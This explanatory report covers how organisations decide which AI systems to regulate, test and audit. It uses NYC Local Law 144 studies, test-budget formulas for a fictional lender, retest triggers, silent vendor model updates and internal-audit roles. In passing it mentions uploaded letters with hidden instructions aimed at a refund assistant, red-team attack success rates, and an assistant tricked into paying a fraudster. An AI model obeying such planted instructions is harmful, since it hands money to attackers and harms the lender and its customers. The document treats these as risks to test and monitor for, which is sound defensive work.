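### What happened when New York City let employers decide

The EU's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so there is no record of how honestly companies classify their systems under them. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. The employer must publish a summary of an audit from the past year and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

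The law covers a tool only if its output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if the lender chooses whom to interview by giving the tool's score 40% of the weight, and a skills test and the recruiter's opinion 30% each. It would stop applying if the lender changed the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, even though the tool and most of the interview list could stay the same.

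For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

An employer doesn't have to publish anything or tell the city if it has no such tool, or if it has one and has decided that the law doesn't apply. An outsider therefore can't tell from a missing page whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Because of it, the study doesn't show that more than 95% of the employers broke the law.

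The compliance rate is unknown because the study could not determine how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 audits would mean a rate of about 5% if the law covered all of them, but 90% if it covered only 20. A larger study that used the same method could not determine the rate either.

The published audits report an impact ratio for each group, which is that group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above it. The tools may have been that fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the result, since an employer with a bad audit has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

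The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The department mostly waited for complaints, which can't work well when applicants don't know that a tool has scored them. Even people who wanted to complain could have trouble, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place.

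The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. This comparison is better evidence of weak enforcement than the student study, because both teams examined the same companies. It doesn't give a non-compliance rate for the whole city, because the sample was small, the 17 instances were only potential breaches, and the auditors had the same difficulty telling who was covered.

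The EU's register would solve part of this problem, because a vendor that claims the exemption has to say so. But a vendor that decides its product isn't on the Annex III list doesn't have to register it.

### The same tool under a state law

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, finalised in 2025, cover "significant decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. Other laws often call these "consequential decisions". A business must weigh the privacy risks in writing before it uses automated technology for such a decision. From January 2027, it must also explain the technology to the people affected.

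The regulations apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A human reviewer takes a system out of this category if they understand its output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the three laws therefore depend on different facts:

| Law | What decides whether it applies | Effect of a recruiter who properly reviews every application |
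|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The purpose that the vendor describes | None |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | How much weight the employer gives the score | Takes the tool out of scope if the score isn't the most important factor |
| California's privacy regulations | Whether a person really makes the decision | Takes the tool out of the category for automated decisions |

California's rules might not cover the lender's credit scorer, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes much of what banks collect from loan applicants. A state law on important decisions may therefore apply to the lender's hiring but not to most of its lending.

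### Are fixed lists a good idea?

Because the list is fixed, a vendor can read Annex III of the EU AI Act before it writes any code, budget for the tests and expect its competitors to do the same. The list also protects people who have no say in how a company ranks its own systems by risk. A manager who wants an early launch can persuade a colleague to put a recruitment system in a lower internal risk tier, but can't remove recruitment from the legal list.

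However, a list only limits the argument to a few questions. The manager can still dispute whether the product does recruitment, and the exemption gives them many other points to contest.

Lists also go out of date. Annex III has no entry for agents that move money, so it doesn't cover the refund assistant. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Additions must fall within the eight existing areas. The Commission might add some payment agents under essential services, but a risk in an entirely new area would need new legislation, which takes much longer to pass than AI products take to change.

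Critics also complain that lists ignore context. A café that uses software to rank ten applicants for a summer job falls into the same category as an employer that ranks a million people a year. The exemption depends on the kind of task the software performs, not on how many people it affects or how badly. Supporters of lists can reply that a small employer usually buys its tool from a vendor, which does most of the compliance work once for all its customers. That reply doesn't apply if the café's owner builds the tool.

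A more flexible law could take scale and severity into account, but the company would usually be the one judging them. New York's experience is a good reason to be wary of that. Its rule depends on how much weight a score carries in the employer's hiring process, which applicants and researchers can't see. Whether the software ranks people is a cruder question, but an inspector can answer it by using the product.

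A legislature could also require a company to file a short statement of its reasons when it decides that a law doesn't apply to it. This would take little effort and would give researchers the denominator that Wright and colleagues lacked. The EU had a similar requirement for exempted systems until it removed the reasons from the form.

The lender shouldn't substitute the legal list for its own ranking. When the inventory marks a system "not covered", it should also record who decided that, when, and what description of the system they relied on. Then, if the lender's recruiters start using the searchable database to rank people, someone can see that the earlier decision no longer applies.

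## Choosing what to test with a limited budget, and when to test again

The lender has 6 systems in its high tier, 14 in the medium tier and 30 in the low tier. Suppose it has $300,000 a year for testing. A thorough test of a high-tier system costs about $40,000, a medium-tier test about $7,000 and a quick check of a low-tier system about $1,000. Testing every system once would cost $368,000, which is over budget even before retesting systems that change.

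### Comparing what different tests are worth

The lender can estimate how much loss a test would prevent for each dollar it costs:

$$V = \frac{p \times d \times L}{c}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the system has a serious fault nobody has noticed, $d$ is the chance that the test would find it, $L$ is the loss that fixing it would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of the test. $L$ should include harm to customers and job applicants as well as the lender's own losses.

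The lender has used its credit scorer for years, so it puts the chance of a serious undetected fault at only 0.1, but fixing such a fault would avoid a loss of $2 million. A test costs $40,000 and has a 0.6 chance of finding the fault. The lender also has a new medium-tier tool that reads payslips and estimates applicants' incomes, which an employee then checks. For this tool, it puts the chance of a fault at 0.3, the chance that a test would find it at 0.5, the loss avoided by fixing it at $200,000 and the cost of the test at $5,000.

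$$V_{\text{scorer}} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 2{,}000{,}000}{40{,}000} = 3 \qquad V_{\text{payslips}} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5 \times 200{,}000}{5{,}000} = 6$$

Each dollar spent testing the payslip tool avoids an expected $6 of losses, compared with $3 for the credit scorer. A fault in the payslip tool would cost a tenth as much, but it is three times as likely, and the test costs an eighth as much.

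Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a very similar formula in *Risk Is Not Review Value* for the smaller decision of which AI assistant answers a person should check before users see them. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how easy it would be to correct and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of checking it. In their experiment, half of the 720 answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Ranking by risk alone caught almost as many wrong answers as the full formula, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of them, compared with about 102 under the formula.

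The formula also left more of the severe errors unchecked, because some of them were hard to correct. The lender has less reason to avoid hard problems, because it can stop using the payslip tool if it finds a fault it can't fix.

Ranking tests by value per dollar can go wrong when a company can't buy part of a test. If the lender had only $40,000 and these two tests to choose from, it would buy the payslip test first and couldn't afford to test the credit scorer. It would avoid an expected $30,000 of losses instead of the $120,000 it could have avoided by testing the credit scorer alone. Park and colleagues note that the exact solution is to find the best combination of tests that fits the budget. The lender's 14 medium-tier systems allow only 16,384 combinations, which a short program can compare almost instantly.

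### Why the lender still tests every high-tier system

The numbers in the formula are mostly guesses. If the chance of a fault in the credit scorer were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the value of testing it would rise from 3 to 6 and the two tests would tie. Nobody at the lender can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance in a system they haven't tested. The chance that a test would find a fault is just as uncertain, and an owner who wanted to avoid a test could argue for a low estimate of either.

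The formula also gives a 10% chance of losing $2 million the same weight as a certain loss of $200,000. That is reasonable when the lender can absorb the loss, but not when the loss could put it out of business or when the harm falls on applicants who never agreed to take the risk.

It therefore makes sense to test all six high-tier systems whatever the formula recommends, and to use the formula for the medium tier. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a comparable practice among auditors. It proposes concentrating effort where the most risk remains after accounting for existing controls, though legal requirements and rotation through all areas can also influence the plan.

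| Use of the budget | Systems covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests of the high tier | All 6 | $240,000 |
| Medium-tier tests, chosen with the formula | About 5 of 14 | $35,000 |
| Quick checks of the low tier, chosen at random | 5 of 30 | $5,000 |
| Reserve for testing again after changes | As needed | $20,000 |

Legally required assessments come first. If the hiring tool needs a bias audit, for example, that audit uses some of the medium-tier money even if another test has a higher value.

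The lender should recalculate the values after each test. Suppose the payslip tool passes. A test that finds only half of all serious faults doesn't prove there are none, but the chance of one falls from 0.3 to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.18$$

A second, different test with the same cost and chance of success would then be worth about 3.5 per dollar, so the money might be better spent testing another system.

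### Random checks of the low tier

The formula will almost never select a low-tier system for testing, because the lender has already decided that a failure would do little harm. If that decision was wrong, using the formula repeats the mistake every year. Random checks can find such mistakes because they don't depend on the lender's estimates.

Suppose 3 of the 30 low-tier systems belong in a higher tier, and the lender picks 5 at random. It misses all three only if they are all among the 25 systems it didn't pick:

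$$\frac{25}{30} \times \frac{24}{29} \times \frac{23}{28} \approx 0.57$$

The lender therefore has a 43% chance of picking at least one of them. With 10 checks, the chance is 72%. This assumes that a check always reveals a wrong ranking, which is plausible if staff look up what the system can do and don't just ask its owner. If five checks reveal no mistakes, that is only weak evidence that the ranking is right, because it would happen more than half the time even with three mistakes.

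*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for checks on whether people understand research that AI has automated. Auditors would choose most cases for reasons such as importance or novelty, and pick some at random to track trends. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of all cases would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

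The lender could also split the low tier into two groups before drawing systems at random. Seven systems are in that tier only because a person checks their work. Drawing two of those seven and three of the other 23 would make each of the seven more likely to be tested, and every system could still be selected.

Random selection can also discourage owners from understating risk. If the lender randomly picks five of the 30 systems each year, an owner who has hidden a refund tool has a one-in-six chance of being checked each year and a 42% chance over three years. Those odds won't deter anyone if the only consequence is having to correct a form, but they probably would if the owner had to stop using the tool until it passed a full test. Owners also mustn't learn of the selection early enough to disconnect the tool temporarily before the check.

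### How many tests a system needs

Once the lender has chosen a system, it has to decide how thoroughly to test it. Suppose the refund assistant passes every one of $n$ independent tests that are representative of real use. If its true failure rate is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

$$r_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

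If a system passes all of its n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". A system that passes all 300 tests could therefore still fail 1% of the time, or 1,000 times in 100,000 uses.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses | Cost at $20 a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | $600 |
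| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $60,000 |

Whether 300 tests are enough depends on what one failure costs. The assistant pays about 1,000 refunds a week at $30 each, so a 1% error rate would cost about $300 a week, which the lender could probably tolerate. The payment agent can lose $1 million on a single loan, so even 3,000 tests without a failure would leave far too much risk. Programmers should therefore check its fixed rules directly.

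Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws the same distinction for tests of AI models. Existing sets of test prompts are large enough to provide useful evidence about common harms, but far too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones. For rare harms, finding a better test helps more than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, while ordinary prompts produce harm once in 1,000 tries on the unsafe model and once in 2,000 on the safe one. A single failure of the attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm. These figures are illustrative, and few testers know how often their attacks would succeed against a safe model.

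The rule of three also assumes the tests are independent. If the lender writes 30 customer letters and sends each one ten times, it has run 300 tests but seen only 30 situations, and the real upper bound is between 1% and 10%. Developers' reports can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several published results and finds that one developer counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A reported failure rate of 0% means little if the reader doesn't know how many tests were run or whether the developer rounded the figure.

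The tests also have to resemble real use. Three hundred polite questions in English show very little about how a system handles uploaded letters with hidden instructions. The bound does not apply to attackers who keep trying new methods until one works, because the failure rate then depends on their skill.

### Starting with cheap tests

The lender doesn't have to pay for all 300 tests at once. Singapore AISI recommends starting with a small sample to find obvious problems. If the assistant pays a fraudster in the third test, the lender can stop, fix the fault and start again. The earlier clean results no longer count towards the 300, because the lender has changed the system.

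*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar progression for regulators who require tests of general-purpose models. Its example is a model that might help criminals find and exploit software flaws. Evaluators start with an inexpensive test in which they show the model the faulty lines of code. If it can't exploit the flaw even with that help, it is unlikely to succeed in realistic conditions, and the evaluators may be able to stop. If it succeeds, they still don't know whether it could find the flaw by itself, so they move on to more realistic and expensive tests.

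A cheap test is useful to the lender mainly when the assistant fails it. If a crude attack works, the lender knows it has a problem, but if the assistant resists, a cleverer attack might still work. Before buying a cheap test, the lender should therefore ask which of the possible results would be conclusive.

Mougan and colleagues propose that regulators weigh the information from a test against its cost and its disruption to the company. They concede that researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure that information. The lender's $d$ has the same problem, since it is a single guess at how realistic, sensitive and relevant a test is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise advises evaluators to balance the number of test items against their budget, but leaves open whether cheaper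 versions of a test count as good practice.

The best use of extra money also depends on what the audit is testing for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits that varied in access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, but access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response. The fairness results come from 1,650 small models trained on artificial data, so they may not transfer exactly to a real credit scorer. They still suggest that the lender should pay for more test applications before it spends months negotiating for access to a vendor's model.

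### Deciding what not to evaluate

Even a $40,000 test of the refund assistant can't cover everything. In *Practical Considerations on Quality Evaluation Design for LLM Agent Systems*, the software engineer Miho Ezawa reports on workshops in Japan where participants designed evaluations for a restaurant's order chatbot and a travel-booking agent. They started from several official and industry guidelines, each with its own list of things to evaluate. Ezawa explains that they set different priorities for the two systems, and that the exercise showed how important it is to decide deliberately what not to evaluate.

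Leaving something untested on purpose is better than overlooking it, because someone can later disagree with the decision. The lender might decide not to test whether the assistant gives investment advice, because customers rarely ask for it and a filter blocks the topic. If it writes down these reasons, it will know to reconsider when it removes the filter. For each of the nine or so medium-tier systems that it won't test this year, the lender should also record the system's estimated value and what would move it up the list.

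### What should lead to another test

A passed test lowers the chance of an undetected fault, and later changes raise it again. The lender could use six re-evaluation triggers:

| Trigger | Example at the lender | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The developer replaces the assistant's language model | The earlier test cases first, then more if the results differ |
| New tools or data | The assistant can now change payment dates | The new action, and whether it creates new ways to misuse the old ones |
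| New use | Staff use the meeting summariser in disciplinary hearings | Everything that matters for the new use, after ranking it again |
| Drift | Many more customers start to write in Polish | New cases taken from recent conversations |
| Complaints | Customers report promised refunds that never arrived | The reported failure and similar requests |
| Incident | The assistant pays a fraudster | The method the fraudster used, on every system it might work against |

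Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. It can happen without any change to the software, so companies that don't measure regularly are more likely to miss it than any other trigger for retesting.

Repeating a $40,000 test after every update would use up the lender's reserve before the first test was finished. A cheaper option is a regression test, in which staff run the same cases on the old and new versions and compare the results. Singapore AISI suggests preparing these cases during the original evaluation. The lender might spend $1,000 on a regression test for each update and pay for further testing only if something important has changed.

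The old and new versions have to be compared case by case. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research on "negative flips", cases that a newer model gets wrong but its predecessor got right. Suppose the old version passes 285 of 300 cases and the new one passes 290. The new version looks better, but it may have fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 new ones. If the 15 were clumsy wording and the 10 are payments to the wrong person, the lender shouldn't accept the update.

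### Monitoring between tests

Some triggers arrive in an email from the vendor, but the lender will see drift only if it keeps measuring. For their NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories, most of which the lender could apply to its refund assistant:

- **Functionality:** how many refunds staff later reverse;
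- **Operations:** how often the refund tool is unavailable;
- **Human factors:** whether customers understand the answers, and whether staff notice bad refunds;
- **Security:** how many uploaded letters contain hidden instructions;
- **Compliance:** whether the assistant tells customers that it is an AI;
- **Large-scale impacts:** wider effects on society, which matter more for a developer with millions of users.

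Most of the NIST report is about why this is difficult. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and often didn't know what to measure. To notice that performance has fallen, a company needs a baseline from when the system worked well and a threshold for how much deterioration is too much, and many companies have neither. They may also lack correct answers to compare the system's output with, or receive them late. The lender may not learn that a refund was wrong until an employee reads the case a month later.

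Other problems are more practical. Records may be spread across several companies' computers, people may ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and vendors can release features faster than customers can check them. The report also leaves open what should trigger a re-evaluation and how often companies should re-evaluate without a trigger. The lender's six triggers are therefore sensible precautions, but nobody has shown that they are the best ones.

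### Telling a real problem from bad luck

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating audits as a statistical problem. An auditor states a constraint on the system, such as a maximum error rate, and keeps estimating the risk that the system is violating it. If that risk passes an agreed threshold, someone intervenes. The auditor has to allow for uncertainty because the data may be noisy, late or incomplete.

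Suppose the lender's constraint is that no more than 1% of refunds may be wrong, and an employee checks 100 random refunds each week. The employee can easily find two or three wrong refunds by chance, even when the lender is meeting the constraint. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the employee will find three or more in about 8% of weeks, and four or more in only 1.8%. The lender might therefore wait for four before treating the result as a violation.

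With that threshold, the lender has a 74% chance of noticing in the first week if the error rate jumps to 5%. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is 14% a week, so detection takes about seven weeks on average. If the rate stays at 1%, the lender still has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, because it checks 52 times.

Statisticians have developed methods that limit the total chance of a false alarm across repeated checks, and Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to adapt them to AI. Their paper sets out a research programme but doesn't show that such an audit works on a system like the lender's. Such an audit also can't help a company that hasn't decided what counts as a violation.

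They illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that it was fair because a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for each group. ProPublica and the developer reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they used different definitions of fairness. The lender would have a smaller version of this problem if one employee counted goodwill refunds as errors and another didn't.

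### When a vendor changes the model silently

An event can trigger a new test only if somebody notices it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI model providers disclose about changes after release. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how a customer could stay on one fixed version. Many customers use a general name for a model, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. Only two providers published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to.

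None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model customers now use is the one described in the safety documents. A provider can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model, for example by altering a filter or the system's standing instructions. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose or re-evaluate changes when a system gains new capabilities, when its behaviour drifts, or when they alter certain components. Until providers do this, their customers have to check for changes themselves.

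Such changes seem to happen fairly often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model connections from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gives, which shift if the model changes. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 connections. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, and two replied that they couldn't share details, though one added that it made changes regularly. Most connections showed no changes, and those found weren't necessarily harmful, but a customer who relied on announcements could have missed them.

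Suppose the vendor silently replaces the refund assistant's model on 1 February, and the lender's next yearly test is on 1 December. The new model wrongly approves more refunds. By the time of the test, the assistant will have paid about 43,000 refunds. Event triggers may not prompt an earlier test, because the vendor hasn't announced the change and customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received. Complaints would be a much better warning if the new model wrongly refused refunds.

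The lender could instead run 20 fixed conversations on imaginary accounts every night and look for changes in the answers. Each method would still miss something:

| What happens | Yearly test | Event triggers | Nightly fixed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor announces an update | Finds a fault up to a year late | Lead to a test straight away | Probably notice a large change |
| The vendor changes the model silently | Finds a fault up to a year late | Miss it unless monitoring or complaints reveal it | Probably notice a large change |
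| Customers gradually ask different questions | Finds a fault if the test cases are new | Miss it unless the lender measures drift | Miss it, because the questions stay the same |
| A rare fault has existed since launch | Gives another chance to find it | Miss it until it causes harm | Probably miss it |

A fixed schedule therefore helps catch faults that no event reveals, while triggers lead to earlier testing when the lender knows about a change. The lender could test its high-tier systems every year and after any important trigger. It could also choose some medium-tier systems to test each year, so that each is tested at least once every three years or so.

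Nightly checks can produce false alarms too, since a language model may word the same answer differently each time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model has changed or that it hasn't, and looks for tests that use few tokens and rarely miss a change or report a false one. The lender can reduce false alarms by ignoring the wording and comparing what the assistant did, such as whether it paid the refund.

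If the assistant starts paying refunds it used to refuse, the lender should ask the vendor what changed and limit the refund tool until the vendor answers.

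## Who is responsible for the choice, inside the company and along the supply chain

When a vendor's update changes how the refund assistant behaves, someone at the lender has to notice, someone has to decide whether to retest it, and someone has to pay for any new test. These may be three different people, and they may disagree about whether to retest.

Suppose the head of customer service wants the assistant to let borrowers move their loan payment dates. Customers often ask for this, and the vendor's product already supports it. But the lender's inventory lists the assistant as not allowed to change loans, so someone has to decide whether the assistant needs another thorough test before the new feature launches.

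### From the business owner to the board

The decision starts with the head of customer service, who owns the assistant and describes the change to everyone else. Nobody at the lender knows better what customers ask for or how carefully staff read the difficult cases. The head also has the most to lose from a test. Suppose the new feature would save the department $25,000 a month, while a test would cost $40,000 and delay the launch by two months. If the department pays for the test, its total cost is $90,000, including $50,000 in lost savings.

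The lender expects the test to prevent $150,000 of losses from the assistant wrongly changing payment dates, for a net gain to the company of $60,000. But those losses would appear in the lending department's accounts, while customer service would pay for the whole test. The head of customer service might sincerely describe the change as "a small update to the chat".

The lender can remove most of this conflict by paying for tests from a central budget and charging losses to the department that owns the system. Customer service would then lose $50,000 from the delay but avoid $150,000 of expected losses, so its head would have reason to ask for the test. This doesn't help with harm that costs the lender nothing, such as a borrower's damaged credit record.

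The description then goes to the risk function, the staff who measure and limit the company's risks but don't run its businesses. They know the other 49 systems and their test results, so they can judge whether this change is more urgent than another system's first test. However, they know the assistant mainly through its owner's description. They are blamed for failures they miss but get little credit for useful launches, so they may ask for too many tests. They should be able to delay a launch until a test is complete, and the owner should be able to appeal to an executive.

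US bank regulators used to give more detailed advice on keeping such people independent. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could tie the pay of staff who check models to the quality of their checks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other regulators still mentions conflicts between model developers and validators, but it now judges a validation by its rigour and effectiveness, not by the validators' position in the organisation. An expert quoted in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook* concludes that a bank can defend using outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners.

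The new approach is reasonable, because a separate department achieves little if it doesn't understand the model. But judging the rigour of a validation takes an expert, so it is harder for a board member to check than an organisation chart.

Internal audit is a separate team that takes no part in the launch and checks whether the company's controls work. In the April guidance, the Federal Reserve describes internal audit's role as evaluating whether a bank manages its models rigorously and follows its policies, generally without repeating the validation. At the lender, the auditors might take 20 changes from the software logs and look for the risk function's decision on each. If six of the changes never reached the risk function, the auditors have found a problem that testing the assistant could not reveal.

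Internal auditors gain nothing from an early launch, and their job is to find faults. But they may know little about AI, and checking that a form exists is easier than checking that its contents are true. Although they can't overrule anyone, they report to the board, which can make managers respond.

An executive can overrule both the owner and the risk function. Executives know the company's plans and finances but may see only a one-page summary of the assistant. They also have mixed incentives, because they may earn a bonus for growth and lose their jobs over a scandal.

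The board can overrule everyone, but it may meet only every month or two and knows the least about any single system, so it can do more by setting the rules, such as which launches need a test and who may grant an exception. The 2011 guidance had boards or their delegates approve model risk policies and review them every year. The regulators have replaced these specific duties with a general remark about clear roles and accountability, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, so the lender has to write its own rules.

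### Choosing, testing and accepting the risk

Choosing what to test, testing it and accepting the remaining risk are separate jobs. Suppose testers send a lender's AI assistant 300 requests to move a payment date, and it handles two of them wrongly. At that rate, it would mishandle about 20 of the 3,000 real requests it receives each month. The testers can explain how the mistakes happened, but whether 20 a month is acceptable depends on how much loss to itself and harm to borrowers the lender is willing to accept. An executive should make that decision and answer for it.

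| Job | Who could do it at the lender | What could go wrong if the head of customer service did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | The risk function, with facts from the owner | The head might choose the vendor's product without the payment-date tool |
| Doing the test | Testers who didn't set up the feature | The head's staff might try only requests they already expect to work |
| Accepting the remaining risk | An executive in charge of both customer service and lending | The head might accept losses that fall on other people |

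The risk function shouldn't accept the remaining risk either. If it approved the launch and the assistant then started to fail, it would have to criticise its own decision. A company with 20 employees can't separate all these jobs, but it can still have someone other than the system's owner choose the target.

### What internal audit could look like

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes the auditors' part in this choice at the few companies that train the most capable models. The chief audit executive, who runs internal audit, proposes a plan that usually covers the next 12 months. The board or one of its committees approves the plan, so an executive who dislikes a planned audit can't quietly drop it.

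To write the plan, the auditors trace how a serious risk could lead to harm and list the controls that should prevent it. For cyberattacks that use the company's model, the first control is the capability evaluation, which should detect the dangerous ability. The later controls are the filters that block harmful answers, the monitoring that detects misuse, the team that responds to incidents and the decision whether to release the model. Any of these controls could be audited. An illustrative plan sets aside 100 days to audit the capability evaluation, 100 for the filters and 80 for incident response.

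The paper groups these audits into three levels. The last column of the table applies them to the lender.

| Level | What auditors check at a frontier developer | Cost | How quickly findings go out of date | What the lender's auditors could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations reveal what the model can do, and whether filters hold up under attack | High | Quickly | Whether the developer's results apply to the version in use |
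| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Medium | More slowly | Whether staff would notice and stop wrong payments |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, and whether warnings reach the board | Low | Slowly | Whether anyone launched a system that the risk function had held back |

Audits that cost more also disrupt releases more, so a company might be tempted to audit only its governance, which is the cheapest and least disruptive option. The paper gives the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax as a warning. Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but it left known security holes unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Auditors who read only the documents could have approved its governance.

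Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. The lender's auditors should therefore interview the people who review refunds and look at actual cases, as well as reading the policy.

Much of this also applies to ordinary deployers. The lender can have its board approve the audit plan, and it can audit its systems and governance without specialist knowledge of how language models work. It can't do much at the model level because it has no access to the model's training or internals, but it can check whether anyone read the developer's report before relying on it.

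The best way to staff internal audit may differ between a frontier developer and the lender. A frontier developer has a strong reason to keep auditors in-house, since outsiders with access to an unreleased model could leak it. The lender has no unreleased model to protect, though it does have customer data, and it probably has fewer AI experts. It could employ its own head of audit and hire specialists for particular jobs, which is the most flexible arrangement according to the paper. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a mostly in-house team by 2024.

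Internal audits and outside reviews each have their own conflicts of interest. An employee who moves from the AI team to internal audit shouldn't immediately audit controls they helped design. An outside firm that also sells the lender consulting or software has a reason to judge it leniently.

Auditors commonly review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Annual audits may be too infrequent for a frontier developer's models, but they should suit the lender's governance, which changes less often. When something unexpected happens, such as a department launching an agent without telling anyone, the paper suggests a narrower review that takes six to eight weeks.

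These proposals draw on auditing standards and experience in other industries. The paper doesn't measure whether internal audit has made any AI company safer, so the case for internal audit depends on how closely those industries resemble AI.

### Japan's advice on who should evaluate and when

Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute names the managers who develop or provide AI systems as the main evaluators in version 1.20 of its guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (July 2026). Under the guide, a developer evaluates the training data and the model, and a provider evaluates the system when it builds the model into an application.

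The institute expects people who work directly on a system to evaluate it first, inside their own organisation. It also recommends evaluation by experts who don't work on the system, from the same organisation or another, because they are more objective and can give more independent advice on whether to go ahead. Third-party evaluators complement this work. The executive in charge of the business is ultimately responsible for AI safety and needs to plan for the necessary staff and money.

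This order is practical because the people who built a system know where to look for faults, but it leaves the choice of what to test mostly to people who want to release the system. The institute argues for using independent experts so that evaluations are objective, and its argument applies equally to choosing what to evaluate.

The institute recommends repeated evaluations during development, provision and use, at whatever times are reasonable. Evaluators examine different things along the way, from the training data to the model to the whole system. Version 1.20 of its guide adds the whole agent system, which isn't in the latest English version, Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (version 1.10, 2025). The new version places agent evaluations in the development and provision phases, but the institute also wants companies to keep observing how agents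 behave. For the lender, that would mean testing the payment-date tool before launch and monitoring it afterwards.

The guide is addressed to developers and providers, which can include deployers. It mentions business users only as people who may also find it helpful. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイドのご紹介* (2025), an introduction for companies, defines a provider as any business that builds AI into an app, product, existing system or business process and offers the resulting service, even if only to its own staff. A business that just asks a chatbot to summarise a research paper is a user.

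The lender would probably count as a provider because it connected its own refund tool to the vendor's product. Treating a company that adds a tool as a provider is sensible, because the tool creates behaviour that nobody upstream could have tested. However, this criterion doesn't cover some harmful uses, such as a recruiter asking an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants.

In version 1.20, the Japan AI Safety Institute also suggests checking how a company manages AI agents. Evaluators would ask whether executives have decided how much risk to accept and whether the company has settled who is responsible when something goes wrong. The institute warns that responsibility can become unclear when agents interact with other agents and outside systems.

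### How a gap opens between three companies

The payment-date feature could go wrong even if every part works as intended. Suppose a borrower asks the assistant to move a payment from the 1st of the month to the 28th, and it does. The lender's software still charges a late fee for any payment that arrives after the original date. The borrower complains, and the assistant refunds the fee because the lender's rules allow refunds after an agreed date change. The borrower can do this every month and never pay on time.

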